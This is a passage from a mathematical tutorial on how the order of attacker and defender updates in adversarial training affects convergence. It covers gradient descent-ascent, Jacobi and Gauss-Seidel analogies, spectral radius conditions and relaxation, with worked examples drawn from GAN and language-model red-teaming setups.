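# Simultaneous and alternating updates in adversarial training: when attacker and defender converge

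## Attacker, defender and the order of their updates

Adversarial training is a family of machine-learning methods in which a defender and an attacker train against each other. The defender learns to give correct or safe outputs, and the attacker learns to produce inputs that make the defender fail. As each one improves, the other's problem changes, so neither trains toward a fixed target. Training may converge, cycle or diverge.

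In simultaneous updates, the attacker and defender both compute their steps from the same old pair of models. In alternating updates, one steps first, and the other computes its step against the updated opponent. In some simple games, this choice alone determines whether a run stays bounded or diverges. It is much less clear how far this carries over to neural networks, and to language models in particular.

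### The game and its players

The usual way to write the problem is as a minimax game:

min over x of max over y of f(x, y)

Here x stands for the defender's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), y for the attacker's, and f for a loss, which is high when the defender does badly. The defender lowers f and the attacker raises it.

The attacker can be a search procedure instead of a model. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers against such a search. For each image, the search looks for the small change, within an allowed set, that raises the classifier's loss the most. It uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss and returns to the allowed set if the step has left it. The classifier then trains on the altered images. Here y is the list of alterations,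 one per image.

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one neural network, the generator, turns random noise into fake images, and another, the discriminator, scores how likely each image is to be real. GAN papers usually have the generator minimise the loss. Flipping the sign of the loss makes the discriminator the defender x and the generator the attacker y, without changing any update.

More recently, the attacker has often been a language model. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced AdvGame, in which one language model rewrites a harmful or harmless request while keeping its intent, and a second answers the rewritten version.

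The minimax formula assumes a zero-sum game, in which one party's gain equals the other's loss. In a non-zero-sum game, each party has its own objective, and their payoffs need not sum to zero. Paulus and colleagues chose a non-zero-sum game because an attacker rewarded whenever the defender did badly could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. They instead reward the attacker for getting compliance on harmful requests and refusals on harmless ones.

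Even the ordinary GAN usually departs from the formula. The *DCGAN Tutorial* for the PyTorch library (Inkawhich, 2018) trains the generator to maximise log D(G(z)), where D(G(z)) is the discriminator's probability that a fake is real. In the original game, the generator minimises log(1 − D(G(z))), which gives gradients that are too weak early in training. Both objectives push the generator in the same direction, but with the tutorial's objective the generator's and discriminator's losses no longer sum to zero. Theorems about a single shared f therefore do not automatically apply.

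### Four schedules

Most of the theory concerns gradient descent-ascent (GDA), in which x moves down the gradient of f and y moves up it. Sim-GDA is the simultaneous version, and Alt-GDA is the alternating one. Below, η is the step size, and grad_x f is the gradient of f with respect to x.

```
Simultaneous (Sim-GDA), repeat:
    a = grad_x f(x, y)
    b = grad_y f(x, y)
    x = x - η a
    y = y + η b

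Alternating (Alt-GDA), repeat:
    x = x - η grad_x f(x, y)
    y = y + η grad_y f(x, y)         # x is already the new x

Block alternation, repeat:
    N times: y = y + η grad_y f(x, y)    # x frozen
    N times: x = x - η grad_x f(x, y)    # y frozen

Best responses in rounds, repeat:
    y = the y that maximises f(x, y)     # x frozen
    x = the x that minimises f(x, y)     # y frozen
```

When the attacker and defender strictly alternate, it hardly matters who updates first, because the sequence x, y, x, y, … is just y, x, y, x, … with the first step removed.

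Block alternation is common with language models because switching between two large models at every step is awkward. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) alternate between freezing the attacker and freezing the defender every N steps. The blocks can also be uneven. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes rounds of two attacker training jobs followed by one defender job.

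In the extreme case, attacker and defender alternate best responses, each training until it can do no better against the frozen opponent. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) models adversarial training this way. Real training only approximates this schedule, since a finite number of gradient steps rarely finds the exact optimum.

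Whether a program's updates are simultaneous or alternating depends on which version of the opponent each party's update uses, and the order of the lines alone does not show this. TensorFlow's *Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Network* tutorial computes the gradients for both networks, then updates the generator, then updates the discriminator. These updates are simultaneous, even though one call follows the other, because both gradients are computed before either network changes. Inkawhich's code alternates, because it updates the discriminator first and then runs the fake images through it again, so the generator's gradient comes from the updated discriminator.

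With language models, whether the updates are simultaneous or alternating depends on when the program samples its data. Each iteration of AdvGame samples attacks and answers, has a judge model compare them, updates the attacker, and then updates the defender on the same batch. The defender's update therefore uses attacks sampled before the attacker's latest update, and the updated models are not run against each other until the next iteration. This makes the schedule simultaneous, even though the pseudocode lists the attacker's update first.

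### An equilibrium, and a game that misses it

The natural place for training to end is a Nash equilibrium: a pair (x*, y*) from which neither party gains by changing alone. In symbols, for every x and every y,

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*)

The left half means that the attacker cannot raise the loss by leaving y*, and the right half means that the defender cannot lower it by leaving x*. If f is strongly convex-strongly concave, meaning that it curves upward in x and downward in y by at least a fixed amount everywhere, there is exactly one equilibrium. Neural networks don't have this guarantee. As Zhang (2021) notes in *Differentiable Games*, a lecture at the University of Toronto, a game without this curvature may not have even a local equilibrium.

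An equilibrium does not guarantee convergence, though. The loss f = xy, where each party controls one number, is the smallest example of a bilinear game, one whose loss is linear in each party's parameters. Its equilibrium is (0, 0), because when either number is zero, the other party cannot change the loss. The gradient for x is y and the gradient for y is x. With a step size of 1 and a start at (1, 0), the two schedules run as follows.

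| Round | Simultaneous (x, y) | Alternating (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−2, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (−4, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| 5 | (−4, −4) | (0, −1) |
| 6 | (0, −8) | (1, 0) |

Neither run reaches the equilibrium at (0, 0). The simultaneous run spirals outward, and after six rounds it is at eight times its starting distance from the equilibrium. The alternating run is back where it began after six rounds and will repeat the same loop forever.

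An engineer who recorded the loss after every step of the alternating run would see the sequence 0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 0 repeat. Its average is 0, which is also the loss at the equilibrium. A plot smoothed over one full loop would therefore be a flat line at the equilibrium value, even though the parameters are no closer to the solution than at the start.

*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains why this happens. In a bilinear game with alternating updates, a party's total payoff equals the change in the squared size of its parameters, divided by its step size. If the parameters stay bounded, so does the total, and the average payoff per round shrinks towards zero even if the parameters keep circling.

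### Four things "converge" can mean

Convergence in the strictest sense, called last-iterate convergence, means that the parameters themselves approach an equilibrium as training continues. The alternating run above does not converge in this sense.

It passes a weaker test, which requires only that the average iterate converge, because the mean of its six positions is (0, 0). Many theorems about games prove only this weaker kind of convergence. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that many algorithms converge on average, and that last-iterate convergence typically takes considerably more work in both algorithm design and analysis. The value of convergence on average depends on whether the average can be used. In a matrix game, where a strategy is a list of probabilities over a fixed set of moves, the average of many strategies is itself a strategy. Averaging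 a neural network's weights over a run also gives a network, but that network is not guaranteed to behave like the average of the originals.

In reports of language-model training, "convergence" often just means that the reward curves have gone flat, as when Bullwinkel and colleagues optimise the attacker's and defender's rewards "until convergence". The curves can be flat while the attacker and defender are still circling, as f = xy shows. A flat curve can also mean that learning has stalled. Bullwinkel and colleagues' training method compares the rewards of several attempts at the same task, so a task contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update when all its attempts score the same.

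Most people want adversarial training to produce a defender that holds up against attackers it did not train against. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make the defender fail. Mądry and colleagues point out that if the loss in the minimax formula is small even under the worst allowed alteration, then no allowed attack fools the network. This guarantee covers only the set of allowed alterations, and nobody can write that set down for a language model.

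Training can achieve some of these properties without the rest. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker's prompts grew less varied over training, which may leave the defender weak against other kinds of attack even though the rewards look settled. Balcan and colleagues study a linear classifier whose data contain many features so weak that the attacker can push their averages across the decision boundary. The game has an equilibrium in which the classifier is robust because it ignores those features. Alternating best responses can still fail to reach it, because each newly trained classifier reverses the weights that the last one put on the weak features, and the attacker then pushes those features the other way.

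### Two numbers that predict a run

For simple games, we can work out how training will behave without running it. One round of GDA on f = xy multiplies the pair (x, y) by a fixed matrix, so its long-run behavior depends on that matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how the matrix stretches, shrinks and rotates. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. A linear iteration like this one converges to zero from every starting point exactly when its spectral radius is below 1.

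With a step size of 1, the simultaneous matrix has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). Its eigenvalues are 1 + i and 1 − i, so its spectral radius is √2 (about 1.41), and the distance from the equilibrium grows by that factor every round. The alternating matrix has rows (1, −1) and (1, 0) and a spectral radius of exactly 1, so the attacker and defender circle the equilibrium without converging to it.

For a loss that is not quadratic, the same test works on the matrix of derivatives at the equilibrium, but it only covers starting points near the equilibrium. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) rely on this local version in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*. If the radius is exactly 1, the test can't determine whether the run will converge, diverge or do neither.

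The spectral radius also shows the effect of longer blocks. In the game f = xy, the gradient for x does not change while y is frozen, so N small steps amount to one step N times as long. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) worked out the consequence for a GAN with one parameter per network in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* By their formula, a run on f = xy with steps of 0.1 keeps circling if each party takes fewer than 20 steps per block, and spirals outward if each takes more than 20.

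The second number, the condition number κ, describes the game, not the update schedule. It is the largest curvature or coupling in the problem divided by the smallest own curvature. In the example from Zhang's lecture, f = 0.5x² + 10xy − 0.5y², each party has an own curvature of 1 and the coupling is 10, so κ is 10. Own curvature pulls the run towards the equilibrium while coupling rotates it around that point, so a high κ means strong rotation relative to the pull. Simultaneous steps of 0.1 diverge in this game, with a spectral radius of about 1.35. Steps of 0.01 converge, but the radius is about 0.995, so each round removes only about half a percent of the remaining distance. The plain game f = xy has no own curvature, so it has no finite κ.

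### Why the better schedule is not obvious

Alternating updates use fresher information than simultaneous ones, because the second party responds to the opponent's updated parameters. Long before machine learning, numerical analysts faced the same choice between the Jacobi and Gauss-Seidel methods for solving linear equations. Alternating also saves memory, as Bailey and colleagues mention, because the program doesn't have to keep the old parameters of either network.

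But a party that reacts fully to the other's latest move can also overreact. If x and y in f = xy are restricted to the range from −1 to 1 and the parties take turns playing best responses, they cycle forever, even though each move is the best reply to the one before. When y is 1, the best x is −1. The best y is then −1, after which the best x is 1 and the best y is 1 again.

In a simultaneous step, neither the attacker nor the defender moves second, and the two updates can run in parallel on separate hardware. Paulus and colleagues prefer joint training for language models partly because they think alternation is inefficient and possibly unstable, and partly because joint training seems to them closer to deployment, where models and attacks keep changing together.

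According to Zhang and colleagues, the overwhelming majority of theoretical analyses study simultaneous updates, because a single joint step is easier to analyse than two half-steps in a row. People who train GANs, however, have mostly used alternating updates.

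## Conditions from linear solvers and what they say about best responses

The Jacobi and Gauss-Seidel methods solve a system of linear equations Az = q, where A is a square matrix, q is a list of numbers and z is the list of unknowns. Each method starts from a guess and updates it in sweeps. During a sweep, it solves the first equation for the first unknown, the second equation for the second unknown, and so on, holding the other unknowns fixed. Jacobi takes the values of those other unknowns from the previous sweep, while Gauss-Seidel takes the newest values, including those computed earlier in the same sweep.

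In a quadratic game, the gradient of a party's loss with respect to its own parameters is linear, and the party is at its optimum when that gradient is zero. To play a best response, a party therefore solves a linear equation for its own parameters while the opponent's stay fixed. Simultaneous best responses are the Jacobi method and alternating best responses are the Gauss-Seidel method, so the convergence conditions for those solvers apply exactly.

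### Conditions for the two solvers

Both methods come from splitting the matrix as A = D + L + U, where D holds the diagonal entries, L those below the diagonal and U those above it:

```
Jacobi:         D z_new       = q - (L + U) z_old
Gauss-Seidel:   (D + L) z_new = q - U z_old
```

Each sweep multiplies the error (the guess minus the true solution) by a fixed iteration matrix, which is −D⁻¹(L + U) for Jacobi and −(D + L)⁻¹U for Gauss-Seidel. A run converges if and only if this matrix's spectral radius ρ is below 1. Rannacher's textbook chapter *Iterative Methods for Linear Algebraic Systems* proves this and shows that cutting the error by a factor F takes about ln F / ln(1/ρ) sweeps. At ρ = 0.99, each extra decimal digit of accuracy takes about 230 sweeps.

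Computing the spectral radius of a large matrix takes a lot of computation, so textbooks give conditions that are easier to check but are inconclusive for some matrices. The simplest is strict diagonal dominance, which means that in every row, the absolute value of the diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. Both methods converge under this condition. In a Jacobi sweep, the new error in each unknown is a weighted sum of the old errors in the others. Dominance makes the absolute values of those weights sum to less than 1, so the largest error shrinks with every sweep.

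A second condition, that A is symmetric positive definite, guarantees convergence for Gauss-Seidel but not for Jacobi. It means that A equals its own transpose and zᵀAz is positive for every nonzero z. Solving Az = q is then the same as minimising the function ½zᵀAz − qᵀz, and each Gauss-Seidel update minimises that function over one unknown, so the function never rises and the iterates converge to its minimum. Jacobi can fail because several updates that are each correct alone can overshoot together. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge show that Jacobi also converges if 2D − A is positive definite as well.

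The Stein-Rosenberg theorem of 1948 compares Jacobi and Gauss-Seidel when the Jacobi iteration matrix has no negative entries. In that case, either both methods converge or both fail to. If their spectral radii are neither 0 nor 1, Gauss-Seidel converges or diverges faster than Jacobi. Lecture notes from Rutgers state the convergence part in terms of A itself, which must have positive diagonal entries and no positive entries elsewhere.

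### The conditions in a two-number game

Take the quadratic game

f(x, y) = (a/2)x² + bxy − (c/2)y²

with a and c positive. The defender's own curvature is a, the attacker's is c, and b is the coupling between them. The defender's best response is x = −(b/a)y, and the attacker's is y = (b/c)x. As a linear system, the game has the matrix with rows (a, b) and (−b, c).

With alternating best responses, the defender moves to −(b/a)y and the attacker then moves to b/c times that value. Each full round multiplies y by −b²/(ac), so the Gauss-Seidel spectral radius is b²/(ac). With simultaneous best responses, each player responds to the other's previous value, so it takes two rounds to multiply either value by −b²/(ac). The Jacobi spectral radius is therefore the square root, |b|/√(ac). Both radii are below 1 exactly when b² < ac.

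With a = c = 1, the radii and the number of sweeps that cut the error 1,000-fold are as follows.

| b | Simultaneous radius | Alternating radius | Simultaneous sweeps | Alternating sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | about 10 | about 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | about 66 | about 33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | never | never |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | diverges | diverges |

At b = 10, alternating updates from y = 1 give x = −10, y = −100, x = 1,000 and then y = 10,000. The game is still strongly convex-strongly concave, because that property requires only that a and c be positive.

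Diagonal dominance requires |b| to be smaller than both a and c, so each party's own curvature must exceed the coupling between them. This condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. With a = 4, c = 1 and b = 1.5, the attacker's curvature is smaller than the coupling, but both schedules still converge because the defender's curvature is large enough to keep b²/(ac) at about 0.56.

The other two conditions don't help in a zero-sum game, because the coupling enters the two parties' equations with opposite signs. The matrix with rows (a, b) and (−b, c) is not symmetric unless b is zero. Reversing the signs in the attacker's equation gives rows (a, b) and (b, −c), which is symmetric but can't be positive definite because of the −c on the diagonal. The Stein-Rosenberg theorem doesn't apply either, because the Jacobi matrix has the entries −b/a and b/c, one of which is always negative.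 Replacing x by −x only changes which of them is negative.

In *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Yu (2019) also call simultaneous and alternating updates Jacobi and Gauss-Seidel, and they too note that the theorem does not readily carry over. Their bilinear games have an even more basic obstacle, because with a = c = 0 the diagonal is zero and neither solver can take a step. In game terms, a party with no curvature of its own has no unique best response.

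### Simultaneous best responses are two alternating runs

The alternating radius is the square of the simultaneous one for parties of any size. Let x and y be lists of parameters, and let f = ½xᵀHx + xᵀBy − ½yᵀKy, where H and K are symmetric positive definite. The best responses are x = Py and y = Qx, with P = −H⁻¹B and Q = K⁻¹Bᵀ. The iteration matrices, in blocks, are:

```
Simultaneous:   J = [ 0  P ]     so   J² = [ PQ  0  ]
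                    [ Q  0 ]               [ 0   QP ]

Alternating:    G = [ 0  P  ]
                    [ 0  QP ]
```

The eigenvalues of J² are those of PQ together with those of QP. These two products have the same nonzero eigenvalues, because if PQv = λv and λ is not zero, then multiplying by Q gives QP(Qv) = λ(Qv). The eigenvalues of G are those of QP and zeros. So the spectral radius of G equals that of J², which is the square of the spectral radius of J.

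The same rule holds for a wider class of matrices, called consistently ordered. *Advanced Linear Algebra with Applications* (2026) derives it for a chain of unknowns, each interacting only with its neighbours, and concludes that Gauss-Seidel converges twice as fast as Jacobi. With two unknowns, the two methods can solve the same systems but need different numbers of sweeps, so *Comparative analysis of Jacobi and Gauss-Seidel iterative methods* (2023) is only partly right to describe them as equally effective in that case.

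One can also see the result without algebra. In the simultaneous schedule, the attacker of round 1 responds to the defender of round 0, the defender of round 2 responds to that attacker, and so on. The defender of round 1 responds to the attacker of round 0 and starts a second chain. Neither chain affects the other, so simultaneous best responses amount to two separate alternating runs, each at half speed.

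The factor of two in sweeps may make no difference to training time. If the attacker and defender train on separate hardware, a simultaneous sweep takes only as long as one best response, while an alternating sweep takes two in a row. If the two best responses take equally long, both schedules converge in the same amount of time, but simultaneous updates use twice the computation.

The chain argument isn't limited to quadratic games. Suppose each party always has exactly one best response, which changes continuously with the opponent's strategy. Then alternating best responses reach a particular equilibrium from every start if and only if simultaneous ones do. (With several equilibria, the two chains can settle at different ones, and the simultaneous run then switches forever between two mismatched pairs.) So when two parties with a single equilibrium play exact best responses, update order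 can't determine whether they converge from every start. It can do so only when they stop short of the best response, as they do in real training.

### A claim about convex-concave games

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026) are much more optimistic, writing in an appendix to *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* that alternating best response is guaranteed to converge in strictly convex-concave games when each party solves its problem exactly. They treat the fine-tuning of a language model as a game between the model, called the policy, and a target distribution over answers that the policy learns to match.

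This is false as stated. The game with a = c = 1 and b = 10 meets the condition because strong curvature implies strict curvature, but its alternating best responses grow 100-fold every round.

The error likely comes from Mohri and colleagues' use of a 2001 paper by Tseng on block coordinate descent, a method that updates one block of parameters at a time to lower a single function. This matches the symmetric positive definite case, where each exact step makes progress on that shared objective. In a minimax game, the attacker raises the loss that the defender has just lowered, so the loss can't be used to measure progress.

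The claim also fails in one of the paper's own games. To encourage diverse answers, Mohri and colleagues minimise the negative entropy of the policy's answers, which is low when the answers are spread out. They add β times a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Both best responses can be worked out by hand. Let r be the policy's odds of one answer against another, and let r₀ be the reference model's odds. The target's best response has odds r^(−1/β), and the policy's best response to that target multiplies them by r₀:

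r_new = r₀ × r_old^(−1/β)

On a log scale, each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by −1/β, so alternating best responses converge only if β is above 1. For example, if β is 0.5 and the reference model favours one answer by 4:1, the equilibrium odds are about 1.6:1. In a run that starts from the reference model, the odds go from 4:1 to 1:4, then to 64:1, then to 1:1,024.

None of this undermines the paper's main theorem, which is about where the equilibrium lies, not how to reach it. The objection also mostly doesn't apply to the language-model experiments, because they use an objective that rewards consistent answers, which the paper describes as a cooperative game, and the policy takes small gradient-based steps instead of jumping to its best response.

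### Going only part of the way

Numerical analysts have a standard remedy for steps that overshoot, called relaxation. Each unknown moves only part of the way to its new value, or deliberately goes past it:

new value = (1 − ω) × old value + ω × best response

Setting the factor ω to 1 gives the original method. Values below 1 give under-relaxation, or damping, and values above 1 give over-relaxation. Applying the formula to Jacobi gives the damped Jacobi method, and applying it to Gauss-Seidel gives successive over-relaxation (SOR), a name used even when ω is below 1.

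In ordinary linear systems, the choice of ω can matter far more than the choice between Jacobi and Gauss-Seidel. In Rannacher's comparison on a standard physics problem with about 10,000 unknowns, Jacobi needs roughly 20,000 sweeps, Gauss-Seidel 10,000, and SOR with the best ω only 160.

*Classical Iterative Schemes*, lecture notes from the Berlin mathematics institute WIAS, shows that damping Jacobi by a factor ω changes each eigenvalue λ of the Jacobi matrix to 1 − ω + ωλ. In the two-number game, the Jacobi eigenvalues are ±i·s, where s = |b|/√(ac), so damped simultaneous best responses converge exactly when ω is below 2/(1 + s²). For alternating best responses, Rannacher's formula for the SOR eigenvalues gives a limit of 2/(1 + s), which is looser when s > 1.

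The difference is large in the game with b = 10, where s is also 10.

| Schedule | Converges for ω below | Best ω | Radius at best ω | Sweeps for a 1,000-fold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.0198 | 0.0099 | 0.995 | about 1,390 |
| Alternating | 0.182 | 0.181 | 0.819 | about 35 |

So any ω between 0.02 and 0.18 makes the alternating run converge and the simultaneous run diverge. The order of updates could not affect the outcome with full best responses, but the argument about two separate chains no longer applies to partial steps, because each party's new value depends on its own old value as well as on the opponent's. When a = c = 1, moving a fraction ω of the way to the best response is the same as taking a gradient step of size ω. This is why gradient steps can converge in the b = 10 game, as Zhang and colleagues illustrate, even though best responses diverge.

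In the zero-sum game, shorter steps with ω below 1 work better because every full alternating round lands on the opposite side of the equilibrium. According to Rutgers, the usual strategy with SOR is instead to choose ω above 1, which suits systems whose errors shrink slowly without changing sign. The best ω for the game is 2/(1 + √(1 + s²)), which is below 1 whenever there is any coupling. Even at b = 0.5, where full best responses already converge, an ω of about 0.94 lowers the alternating radius from 0.25 to about 0.06.

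Finding the best ω requires information about the matrix's eigenvalues that takes a lot of computation to obtain, according to WIAS. In the b = 10 game, the best value is also only just below the limit for convergence, so it is safer to guess too low than too high.

### Three parties

With three parties that update separately, one schedule can converge while the other doesn't, even when everyone plays exact best responses. The third party might be a second attacker or a judge model that trains along with the other two. Each party now responds to two others at once, so the simultaneous schedule no longer splits into separate alternating runs.

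A three-by-three matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 everywhere else is symmetric, so it describes three parties that all minimise the same function. Its eigenvalues are 2.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which makes it positive definite, and Gauss-Seidel converges with a spectral radius of about 0.72. Jacobi diverges, with a spectral radius of 1.6. If all three unknowns start at 1, they all move to −1.6, then to 2.56, then to about −4.1. Each party's correction would have been sensible if the other two had stayed put, but all three correct for the same error at once.

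A Cambridge exam question, *Paper 1, Section II, 40C* (2013), uses the same matrix with any number α in place of 0.8. Gauss-Seidel converges for α between −0.5 and 1, but Jacobi only for α between −0.5 and 0.5, so the two differ for any α between 0.5 and 1, not just at 0.8. With damping, simultaneous updates can also converge at α = 0.8, provided each party moves less than about 77 percent of the way to its best response.

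The reverse can also happen. Kettab's *Convergence des méthodes itératives de résolution des systèmes linéaires*, a worked example in French, uses the matrix with rows (1, 2, −2), (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1). In game terms, the first and third parties are adversaries because their pulls on each other have opposite signs. The second party and each of the others pull on each other with the same sign. The runs below start from (1, 1, 1), and the solution is at zero.

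| Sweep | Simultaneous | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| 1 | (0, −2, −4) | (0, −1, 2) |
| 2 | (−4, 4, 4) | (6, −8, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | (24, −28, 8) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0) | (72, −80, 16) |

All three Jacobi eigenvalues are zero, so simultaneous updates reach the exact solution in three sweeps from any start. The Gauss-Seidel spectral radius is 2, and the alternating run diverges. After two sweeps, though, the simultaneous run is four times as far from the solution as when it started, so anyone who stopped it there would conclude that it was diverging. The spectral radius describes long-run behavior and doesn't rule out early growth.

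Alternation is still usually the better choice for linear systems. *Comparative analysis of Jacobi and Gauss-Seidel iterative methods* finds that the advantage of Gauss-Seidel grows with the number of unknowns, though it also confirms that Jacobi sometimes converges when Gauss-Seidel does not. The comparison covers linear systems in general, not games between adversaries. For three or more parties, strict diagonal dominance still guarantees that both schedules converge, whatever the signs of the coupling. It requires each party's own curvature to exceed the combined strength of its coupling to all the others, and neither of these two examples meets that condition.

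With a third party, the order of updates within the alternating schedule also matters. In Kettab's example, reversing the order from 1, 2, 3 to 3, 2, 1 raises the alternating radius from 2 to about 4.8.

The update order matters even in a simple ring, where party 2 responds only to party 1, party 3 only to party 2, and party 1 only to party 3. By a theorem in UCLA's *Linear stationary iterative methods*, updating in the order 1, 2, 3 gives a spectral radius equal to the cube of the simultaneous one, because each response reaches the next party within the same sweep. The order 3, 2, 1 raises the simultaneous radius only to the power 1.5. If the simultaneous radius is 0.5, cutting the error 1,000-fold takes about 10 simultaneous sweeps, between 3 and 4 alternating sweeps in the order 1, 2, 3, and between 6 and 7 in the order 3, 2, 1.

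## Exact results for gradient steps in bilinear and strongly curved games

Gradient steps usually stop short of the best response, so one update order can converge while the other diverges. When the loss is bilinear or quadratic, its gradient is linear, so we can calculate exactly when this happens.

### Spirals and closed loops in f = xy

One round of Sim-GDA on f = xy moves (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx). The cross terms cancel in the new squared distance from the equilibrium:

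(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Every step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²), whatever the starting point. At η = 0.1, the distance grows by half a percent per step and about 145-fold over 1,000 steps. Smaller steps slow the spiral without stopping it. With 10,000 steps of 0.01, which cover the same total step length, the distance still grows by about 65 percent.

Zhang and colleagues give the spectral radius for a game with coupling σ as 1 + η²σ², but it should be √(1 + η²σ²). Their theorem still holds because it is stated in terms of squared distance, which does grow by a factor of 1 + η²σ².

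Alt-GDA keeps the quantity x² + y² − ηxy constant. Each step updates x to x′ = x − ηy and then y to y′ = y + ηx′. Before the step, the quantity is x(x − ηy) + y² = xx′ + y². After the step, it is x′² + y′(y′ − ηx′) = x′² + y′y. Substituting y + ηx′ for y′ gives x′(x′ + ηy) + y², which is also xx′ + y² because x′ + ηy = x.

For η below 2, the points with the same value of this quantity form an ellipse around the equilibrium, and the run stays on it. With η = 1, the alternating run goes from (1, 0) through (1, 1) and back, and the quantity equals 1 at all six positions. At η = 0.1 the ellipse is nearly a circle, with its longest radius about 5 percent longer than its shortest.

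At η = 2 the quantity becomes (x − y)². Its level sets are pairs of parallel lines, so the iterates can move arbitrarily far from the origin. Starting from (1, 0), they go to (1, 2), (−3, −4), (5, 6) and (−7, −8). Zhang and colleagues wrongly include this boundary value in their theorem that Alt-GDA stays bounded. Above 2, the distance from the origin grows exponentially.

A game with many parameters, f = xᵀBy, splits into independent two-parameter games, one for each singular value σ of the coupling matrix B. The singular values measure how strongly B stretches in each of its principal directions. In each small game, ησ replaces η, so the limit for Alt-GDA is η < 2/σ_max, where σ_max is the largest singular value.

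Changing the step size during the run does not help either. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, prove that no schedule of non-negative step sizes makes GDA converge on a bilinear game. For f = xy, they consider runs started from every point of a small disc. If all these runs converged to the equilibrium, the disc's area would shrink to zero. But a simultaneous step with sizes α for x and β for y multiplies the area by 1 + αβ, which is never below 1. An alternating half-step leaves the area unchanged because one of the two sizes is zero.

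Making one of the step sizes negative in the same formula can make the updates converge. Suppose x steps forward while y steps backward, and then they swap. With a step size of 1, the run from (1, 0) goes to (1, −1) and then to (0, 0). With a step size of η, the two steps together multiply both x and y by 1 − η². Both parties use old values throughout, so simultaneous updates can solve this game, provided that each party periodically makes its own objective worse.

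These results all concern the last iterate. The average of the iterates over a run can still approach an equilibrium. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) studies this kind of convergence.

### One extra factor of λ

There is a quick way to get the alternating result from the simultaneous one. Look for runs in which every round multiplies both x and y by the same number λ, which may be complex. In the game f = σxy, such a run must satisfy these equations:

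```
Both schedules:   (λ - 1) x = -ησ y
Simultaneous:     (λ - 1) y =  ησ x
Alternating:      (λ - 1) y =  ησ λ x
```

The alternating version has an extra λ because y responds to the new x, which is λ times the old one. Combining the equations for x and y leaves one polynomial per schedule:

```
Simultaneous:     (λ - 1)² + η²σ²   = 0
Alternating:      (λ - 1)² + η²σ² λ = 0
```

The product of the quadratic's two roots is its constant term, which is 1 + η²σ² for simultaneous updates and 1 for alternating updates. The roots therefore cannot both be smaller than 1 in absolute value, so neither schedule converges.

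Zhang and Yu prove that this substitution works for every linear method that uses a fixed number of past rounds. They write the polynomial as p(λ, γ), where γ multiplies each term that makes the later party's update depend on the earlier party. Setting γ to 1 gives the simultaneous method, and γ to λ the alternating one. They can then use a criterion that Schur published in 1917 to check whether all the roots lie inside the unit circle without solving for them.

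### Three ways to make bilinear games converge

Zhang and Yu apply this test to three common modifications of GDA. The updates for x are below, where g is the current gradient with respect to x. For y, the gradient terms have the opposite sign.

```
Extragradient:   (x_look, y_look) = one trial GDA step of size s from (x, y)
                 x_new = x - η grad_x f(x_look, y_look)

Optimistic:      x_new = x - η g + θ g_previous

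Momentum:        x_new = x - η g + β (x - x_previous)
```

The exact conditions are long when each party has its own settings. If both parties use the same positive η, s and θ, the conditions simplify to those below, which must hold for every singular value σ.

| Method | Simultaneous updates converge when | Alternating updates converge when |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GDA | never | never |
| Extragradient | η < 2s / (1 + s²σ²) | η < 2 / (σ + sσ²) |
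| Optimistic | θ < η < 3θ and θ²σ² < (3θ − η)/(3θ − η + 2(η − θ)) | θ < η and (η + θ)σ < 2 |
| Momentum | never | −1 < β < 0 and ησ < 2(1 + β) |

For the optimistic method, alternating updates converge for every parameter setting where simultaneous updates do, and for some others. In the standard version, where η is twice θ, simultaneous updates converge when θσ is below about 0.58, and alternating updates converge when it is below about 0.67.

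Extragradient is the exception. In f = xy, the trial step turns x's update into x − η(sx + y), which is what plain GDA would do if f had curvature s in x. The trial step therefore adds a pull towards the equilibrium that the game itself lacks. But if that pull is stronger than the coupling, alternating updates tolerate only shorter steps than simultaneous ones. With s = 2 and η = 0.7, the simultaneous run converges with a spectral radius of 0.81, while the alternating run diverges with a radius of 1.15. Zhang and Yu prove that the alternating range contains the simultaneous one only under an extra condition, which is 2ηs + η² < 2/σ_max² when both players use the same settings. In the ordinary version, where s equals η, both schedules converge for η below 1/σ_max.

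Momentum adds a fraction β of the last move to the current one. In ordinary minimisation β is positive, which speeds up progress along a steady direction. In a bilinear game the direction is always turning. The last move followed an earlier tangent of the circle, and seen from the current position that direction leans outward. Adding part of it pushes the run away from the equilibrium, and subtracting part of it pulls the run in. For small steps, each round multiplies the distance by about the following factor:

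```
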